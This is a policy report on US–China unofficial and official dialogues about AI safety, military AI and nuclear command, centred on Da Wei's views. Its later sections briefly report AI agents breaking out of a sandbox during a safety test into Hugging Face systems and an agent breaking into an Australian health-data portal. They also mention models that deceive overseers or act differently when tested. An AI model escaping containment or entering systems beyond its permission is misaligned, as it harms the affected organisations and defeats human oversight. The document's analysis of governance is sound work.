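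The definitions of "loss of control" also differ in scope. The American experts mean that people can no longer direct or oversee an AI system, for instance because it deceives them or copies itself. Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote the Chinese entry, also includes a system that fails to pursue the goals people intended, even if they can still switch it off. He also includes the danger that terrorists could learn from a model how to build nuclear or biological weapons. If each country used its own experts' definition, a promise to report every "loss of control" would oblige China to report far more than the United States.

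Li also suggests borrowing legal tests for a state's control over an armed group. Under the stricter test, "effective control", a state is responsible for an act only if it is proven to have directly ordered it. If applied to AI, this test could let a government disown an attack that its own system began without orders.

### Proposals on military AI

In April 2024, shortly before the first official US–China talks on AI, Brookings published the two teams' points of agreement. The teams agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, especially the rules that attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. They also agreed that such weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control, and that people must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it.

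These principles leave open which dangers to deal with first. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson, a Brookings scholar, divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases: a technical failure or a government decision starts it, a platform acts, the action causes harm, and the injured state responds. She suggests that governments could rank the possible causes by probability and seriousness, by the number of scenarios they can foresee, or by how soon a technology will be ready for use. She concedes that nobody can yet estimate the probabilities and that the other two methods are also imperfect. Replying in the same paper, Sun Chenghao prefers to begin with technologies close to deployment while watching for others that might suddenly catch up.

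Kahl thought verification would be a harder problem than agreeing on a ranking. An inspector would struggle to tell military software from civilian software, or a drone that uses AI from one that doesn't, and an inspection thorough enough to tell them apart could expose military secrets. He therefore favoured steps that would be useful without full verification. These steps and the other participants' proposals fall into three groups.

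**Nuclear systems.** Kahl proposed that both countries promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command, control and communications. Sisson made a narrower proposal later, in September 2026, when she and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University published paired essays at Brookings under the title *Advancing human control of military AI*. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reported that she wanted only humans to have authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other side's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Her rule would still allow a person to order such an attack, whereas Kahl's pledge would ban any use of AI to interfere with nuclear command systems.

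Jiang wanted explicit red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and protection for energy, finance and healthcare. Sun, writing in the 2026 CISS collection, called a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He suggested extending the principle of human control to Britain, France and Russia, and to other strategic weapons. Qi Haotian of Peking University pointed out in the same collection that control over the launch button is only part of the problem, because AI can influence a decision at many earlier points, for example by filtering the warnings leaders see.

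On conventional weapons, Kahl asked for a pledge that a person would approve any use of weapons in peacetime encounters, such as when fighter jets intercept a foreign aircraft. For identifying targets in lethal operations, Sun wanted a person to approve each action or at least supervise and be able to intervene, but he thought some reconnaissance and logistics systems could eventually run without constant human control. He warned that in many systems the human role is already little more than formal approval, so governments should have to demonstrate that the control is real. He also wanted the major powers to agree on which military uses of AI are off limits. Jiang called for a shared definition of meaningful human control, which the two glossaries still lack.

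Kahl made the most proposals on escalation. He wanted advance notice of exercises with AI-enabled systems such as drone swarms, standard procedures for communicating after an accident, exchanges on how each military tests its systems, and a promise never to fake official messages with AI. Sun added advance notice of deployments and joint crisis simulations. Xiao was more cautious and wanted each side to mark out the sensitive areas where cooperation is impossible, stop enlarging them, and exchange safety practices in the remaining areas.

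Jiang proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack. Officials could use the hotline to explain that the action was accidental or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubted that anyone would answer in time. Chinese officials refused American calls during the balloon crisis of February 2023, and she said nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk before the top leadership has decided on a response, which can take days.

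Qi's version partly answers her objection. He would use the channel only to establish whether an AI-related anomaly is real, whether it is spreading and whether someone has faked it, and would leave the question of blame for later. A short standard form would give the time of the incident, the affected sector and the steps taken to contain it. A duty officer could send the form without a political decision, but only if Beijing had authorised this beforehand.

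Da has publicly supported part of this agenda. He argued for hotlines and regular military contact in relation to ships and aircraft, but he has also named uncontrollable AI and terrorist misuse as shared dangers. In the statements cited here, he does not endorse the Chinese test for unacceptable weapons, Jiang's red lines or Sun's rules for different military tasks.

### The Carnegie and European dialogues

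Da took a more visible part in an online dialogue with the Carnegie Endowment on 3 April 2025, co-chairing it with Rick Waters, director of Carnegie China. According to CISS (2025), the participants discussed US–China competition and cooperation in AI and its spread to developing countries. They agreed on the need for closer coordination on AI safety standards, and discussed a global mechanism to watch for misuse by non-state groups. In closing, Da and Waters said that cooperation was still possible through industry dialogues, multilateral bodies and meetings in third countries. Those remarks were general and fit Da's usual emphasis on keeping channels open.

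In 2024 and 2025 the centre also held four rounds of China–Europe dialogue with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation organisation. A CISS report describes two scenarios. In one, a military decision-support system mistakes a civilian ship for a threat, and the countries involved have no common procedure for sorting out the error. The other concerns an AI-enabled weapon in a land war and whether the algorithm's makers, the operator or the commanders should answer for its actions.

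The participants wanted to begin with technical problems such as reliability and then share information about vulnerabilities and serious incidents. They also recommended slowing AI-assisted decisions to leave time for human judgement, but admitted that there may not be enough time to do this in an emergency.

### Are the right people in the room?

Sun Chenghao, a member of the Chinese team in the Brookings dialogue, has criticised the mix of people in such talks. In *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, Xu and Sun (2024) wrote that most participants in Track II talks on AI were foreign-policy and military professionals, with few technical experts or people from industry. They feared that this led to a narrow focus on geopolitics, and argued that scientists could work together on safety tests and keep the discussion less political.

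The 2024 glossary group supports his point. Only one of its 14 members, Xie Haibin of the National University of Defense Technology, belonged to an AI or engineering department, and none came from a company. Xiao said the Chinese side could draw on a wider pool of nearly 30 experts, some of whom contributed without attending every meeting. The American side had some industry experience through Meserole, who by 2025 was running the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety.

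Sisson's defence of her own approach also works as a reply. She wrote that highly technical discussions of military AI are too narrow for policy and impenetrable to decision-makers. That is a good reason to have diplomats and strategists draft a rule on who may authorise an attack, but a weaker one for proposals to exchange testing methods or diagnose a malfunction within minutes, which depend on engineers. Lu Chuanying, another Chinese participant, drew a similar lesson from cyberspace, where governments agreed on norms they lacked the technical means to verify and later accused each other of breaking them.

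### Did any of it reach governments?

The dialogue's most likely influence on policy is the principle that people should control the use of nuclear weapons. The two teams published it in April 2024, and the presidents endorsed it in Lima that November. At the webinar, Kahl linked the endorsement to the dialogue and said the participants were proud. Andrew Forrest, Minderoo's founder, credited the glossary specifically, which is doubtful because neither of the 2024 glossaries has an entry on nuclear launch decisions. The order of events fits Kahl's account, but officials could have reached such a simple principle without the scholars.

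The participants had ways to reach officials. Kahl had held one of the Pentagon's most senior posts. The Chinese glossary group included two scholars from the military's National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels. CISS also does research for the foreign, science and finance ministries. But no official on either side has said publicly that the dialogue changed a decision.

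Even sympathetic accounts suggest that unofficial talks do not reliably influence policy. Qi wrote that Track II talks had had "tangible policy impact", but gave no example and then asked for bureaucratic barriers to be broken down. The China–Europe report recommended inviting officials as observers so that more of the discussion would turn into policy. Nearly five years of unofficial talks preceded the official AI talks of 2024. Ryan Hass, who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, nevertheless called the official talks "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), because the two governments had arrived with different expectations.

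Edelman, a former US official, told sceptics in the same conversation that officials have no time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study of each problem, so they rely on outsiders to explore ideas that governments can adopt or disown. This is a sensible account of what Track II is for, but success is hard to prove because an official who borrows a deniable idea has little reason to say where it came from. Hass added that progress had been uneven, with meetings that seemed to achieve nothing followed by sudden advances.

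By mid-September 2026 neither government had publicly endorsed Sisson's or Jiang's proposals. Chinese participants at least have a clear office to send proposals to. AsiaOne noted that China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms-control department, while in Washington the work is spread across the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other bodies.

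## What does Da Wei expect from official US–China talks on AI?

Da Wei expects the official talks on AI to continue but achieve little in the near term. In September 2026 he said they had produced nothing substantive. In November he predicted that they would focus more on dangers to both countries, such as terrorists misusing AI.

### The official record

| Date | Place | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | First official talks on AI, without an agreement |
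| 16 November 2024 | Lima | Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Beijing | Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new AI dialogue between governments |
| 20–23 September 2026 | New York and Washington | First session of the new dialogue, held during trade talks |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Washington | Agreement on a channel for AI incidents and on another session in November |
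| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi discussed AI, and the US side later reported an agreement on military decisions |

The Geneva talks grew out of the San Francisco summit of November 2023. After the talks, the Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American "restrictions and pressure", according to SecurityWeek's *In First AI Dialogue, US Cites ‘Misuse’ of AI by China*. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that Washington sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while Beijing sent foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Helen Toner of Georgetown University said at the time that the real test was whether the talks continued, but they stopped for two years.

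The Public's Radio (2024) reported that the Lima statement was the first in which China accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden's national security adviser called it an important first step. The requirement covers only that decision, so either country can still let AI analyse warnings of an attack or help to plan one.

After the Beijing summit, the Chinese foreign ministry gave no details of what the new dialogue would cover. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said it would aim to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors and could start within four to eight weeks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue* in the newsletter aisafetychina. The dialogue took about eighteen weeks to start.

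On 20 September Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security, as Sedensky (2026) reported for the Associated Press. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the AI discussion did not cover chip export controls. Both governments agreed to the incident channel during Xi's visit. China's commerce ministry announced that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng would lead the dialogue and hold the next session by the end of November.

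It is hard to tell how far the channel has got. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, said in the state broadcaster CCTV's programme *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) that he understood it was already running. But six weeks later, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

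### Did the November session take place?

On 10 November Bessent said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The presidents discussed AI on 19 November, but it is unclear whether officials held the separate session they had promised. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention one. On 24 November, Caixin, a Chinese news outlet, still described the session as planned for that month in a caption to an essay by Gilad Abiri. Neither government appears to have announced a result by then.

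The main news from Shenzhen came from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond Lima, where the US and Chinese presidents required human control only over the use of nuclear weapons. According to CCTV, they affirmed only that AI for other military uses should be developed prudently and responsibly. However, Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, and did not mention a military agreement. Bessent also described the agreement's scope in two ways, first as "any military decisions" and then as "major military actions".

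A requirement for human involvement can be easy to meet, as a case reported by CNN and retold by CCTV shows. An American intelligence analyst used a chatbot that wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material, and US forces prepared to board the ship. They stopped when an officer looked into the report and found that AI had helped to write it. If the officer hadn't checked, the boarding would have complied with the rule Bessent described, because people would have ordered it and carried it out.

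### Da's verdict in September 2026

*Phoenix Weekly* published its interview with Da at 7 p.m. Beijing time on 24 September (7 a.m. in Washington), before Trump and Xi held their talks that day. Da knew that the AI dialogue had become part of the trade negotiations, but he could not take the summit's results into account. He called the dialogue a new channel, so his remark that it had produced nothing substantive seems to refer to the 2026 talks, which had barely begun.

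The incident channel has since made that remark out of date, at least on paper, but Da's reason for expecting slow progress still applies. He said that besides wanting to cooperate, the two sides have to define the issues, find a common language and write rules that both can accept. His example from the unofficial dialogue was "frontier large model", a basic term that the two sides could define by different criteria.

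Chinese accounts of the plans for November support him. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to CCTV, spoke to people involved in the talks for *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published in early October. It expected negotiators to begin by agreeing on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. They would then have to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what to do when a government fails to report one. An alert system is of little use until they settle these questions, because each government could honestly conclude that an incident fell below the threshold.

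The two governments do not agree on what to call the technology. The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But China's commerce ministry used "artificial intelligence" in its account of the September talks. In Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi refers to artificial intelligence and Trump to super intelligence.

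In his 2026 remarks on AI, Da mentions neither Geneva nor Lima. He counts the San Francisco summit among the moments when relations stabilised, but does not discuss the AI talks that followed from it. He describes human control of nuclear command and launch systems as an idea scholars had proposed, although the two countries' presidents had endorsed a narrower version in Lima. His published comments on the meetings of 2023 and 2024 therefore give little evidence of how he judged official AI diplomacy at the time.

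### Which topics does he think are hardest?

Da considers the protection of minors and action against AI-generated child sexual abuse material to be among the easier subjects for talks. They are less sensitive, he says, and the parties' positions are fairly close. Both governments could cooperate on them without revealing military secrets or slowing their companies' best models. Da adds that these subjects are on a different level from national security. Success there could give officials practice in working together, but it wouldn't show that they can manage a military crisis.

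Da Wei puts loss of control over AI among the hard topics because it touches each country's security. He says that to negotiate seriously, the two sides would have to overcome zero-sum thinking, the belief that one side's gain must be the other's loss. A government that slows down to make AI safer could fall behind.

Nuclear command is also difficult because, according to Da, the principle of human control has no mature plan for implementation or verification, and the subject is extremely sensitive. Colin Kahl's warning that inspections of military AI could expose secrets applies especially to these systems. Even if both sides accepted inspections, the software could be changed a day after it passed.

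James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, also doubts that arms control is the right model at this stage. At a Brookings event on 6 October, he said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data needed to negotiate arms control. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

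Da's colleague Xiao Qian agrees with him about which subjects are easiest to discuss. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) suggests that child protection, employment and education may be the least sensitive. But she considers misuse by non-state actors the most promising area for early cooperation, starting with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons. She proposes that the two governments list the critical infrastructure that deserves special protection and the cyber activities that both consider unacceptable.

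### Can the two countries separate safety from rivalry?

In his November interview with Yicai Global, Da called AI the most important issue between the two countries. He described their rivalry as almost zero-sum "from a certain perspective", but said they share an interest in preventing loss of control and misuse. He counted as misuse both terrorism and the use of AI by companies and individuals to invade people's privacy or make illicit profits.

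This is consistent with his September ranking, because governments can share an interest and still find it hard to negotiate over. But safety and competition are harder to separate than he suggests.

Misuse is a good example. In May, Bessent announced the aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Leading Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, so a strict rule would hurt them much more than American companies that keep their best models on their own servers. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also warned in May against making AI security an "all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models and scientific exchange, according to aisafetychina. The two governments could disagree over such a rule even if both sincerely want to stop terrorists.

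Work on loss of control can also reveal capabilities. To find out whether a model could escape from its developers, a laboratory has to measure how well the model can break into computers, which rivals would like to know. Singer would therefore limit what the two sides share. They could compare how they organise "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave before its release. They should not reveal how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could make a model more dangerous.

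Two speakers at the Brookings event also suggested safe topics to start with. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed technical exchanges on how to test models that may behave differently when they detect a test, and on how to build "sandboxes", closed environments that isolate a model from other systems. Kyle Chan of Brookings would begin with incidents that are already partly public.

In one such incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandbox during an internal safety test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xiao wrote that an open-source Chinese model reportedly helped contain the damage. A government warning another country about a similar breakout would need to describe which systems were in danger and how to stop the agents, but not how the company had trained them.

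Safety is therefore easiest to separate from rivalry in emergency warnings and general testing methods, and hardest in rules about who may build or release a model.

American policy in November shows how closely competition and safety remain connected. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Xiao had urged both governments to avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue. The presidents discussed AI anyway, which suggests that the rivalry does not automatically stop such talks. But Bessent also said that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. If he is right, Washington has a safety reason to compete harder.

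### Da's outlook for the second Trump administration

Da attributes much of the slow progress to the way Trump governs. He told *Phoenix Weekly* that in Trump's first term, experienced officials such as Rex Tillerson, Mike Pompeo and Robert Lighthizer had their own policy ideas and held Trump back. Trump came to believe that they had taken him hostage. In his second term, he has surrounded himself with people who value loyalty and mostly lack experience in the executive branch. Policy now reflects Trump's wishes more closely, but officials wait for his orders.

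The AI talks only partly fit this account. Bessent publicly proposed the incident channel before the summit and kept promoting the dialogue afterwards, so at least one senior official has been active. But he depends on the president, who said when he agreed to the channel in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Waiting for orders is a problem in China too, although Da presents it as an American one. Chan said the official dialogue mattered because it showed that China's top leaders had given a "green light" for discussion. Xiao criticised Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda, which left the United States to shape much of the discussion.

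Da sees more room for cooperation on global issues than on strictly bilateral ones, but he thinks the Trump administration has little interest in global issues. AI safety is both a global and a bilateral issue. Trump's opposition in Shenzhen to global regulation that could constrain AI, reported in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), supports Da's view. Trump has been more willing to accept a direct arrangement with Xi, which suggests that a bilateral alert system has better prospects under him than a treaty.

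Da listed the AI dialogue as part of the trade channel without saying whether he approved. The arrangement gives AI a place in the most active channel between the two governments, whose leaders have access to both presidents. It also makes AI compete with every other item under negotiation. In the commerce ministry's summary of the September talks, AI comes seventh of ten items, after coal, farm goods and financial services. The same negotiators also handle a tariff truce that now runs only until 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, either side could suspend the AI talks in retaliation. The arrangement also makes it easier to revive the idea of "chips for safety", in which the United States would ease export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Singer says Washington should reject such an exchange.

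Da expected the meetings late in 2026 to be less important than the Washington summit. He said the leaders would have limited time at multilateral events and would mainly carry forward what they had agreed in September. The results of the Shenzhen meeting broadly fit this forecast. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, and left the tariff cuts and the future of the truce for a meeting in Miami in December.

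*Phoenix Weekly* headed the last part of the interview with the claim that the midterm elections would have limited effect on US–China relations. That would follow from Da's view that Trump personally decides policy. But Da spoke before the vote, in which the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. Yicai said in November that the result had introduced "new variables" into US policy towards China. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) also thought that the changed politics in Washington would test the détente. Congress cannot make Trump pursue AI talks with Beijing, but it can hold hearings on them and make concessions politically harder for him.

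### What do others expect?

Singer was the most hopeful of three other writers who made forecasts before the Washington summit. In May he argued that China was taking extreme risks more seriously than it had in 2024. His evidence was that Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for such risks, and that a co-founder of the American company Anthropic had said the results resembled Anthropic's. He wanted narrow talks about testing, with AI developers closely involved, and thought a grand bargain on AI was neither realistic nor desirable.

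Xiao's aims are similarly modest. She wants the talks to reduce misunderstandings and prevent avoidable crises while competition continues. Da stresses how hard it is to define terms and verify promises, whereas Xiao says the main obstacles to cooperation on misuse are political, since experts already discuss many of the technical questions. Her first step would be to name emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. She also sees a gap between the companies and universities that understand frontier AI and the officials with the authority to act in a crisis.

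James Palmer, a deputy editor at *Foreign Policy*, was the most pessimistic. *Why Trump and Xi Won't Cooperate on AI Safety* (Palmer, 2026) argued that the American technology elite worries about superintelligence, while Chinese officials worry about technical failures and economic effects such as youth unemployment. Palmer overstates this difference, because China's foreign-policy establishment also discusses loss of control. In May 2026 CICIR, Da's former institute, warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. Ten days after Palmer's column appeared, the two governments had agreed on the incident channel, which is more than he led readers to expect.

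Palmer's other argument is stronger. Beijing can impose rules on its technology companies almost at will, while American companies can resist through lobbying and the courts, and new American rules would need legislation. Chinese leaders might therefore see an unkept American promise as bad faith. The incident channel has the same weakness, because governments often depend on companies to tell them what has happened. According to CCTV, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health-data portal in June 2026. The company noticed only in August and told Australia on 10 September. If the portal had been Chinese, a hotline between Washington and Beijing would not have helped for the first two months, because nobody at OpenAI knew about the break-in.
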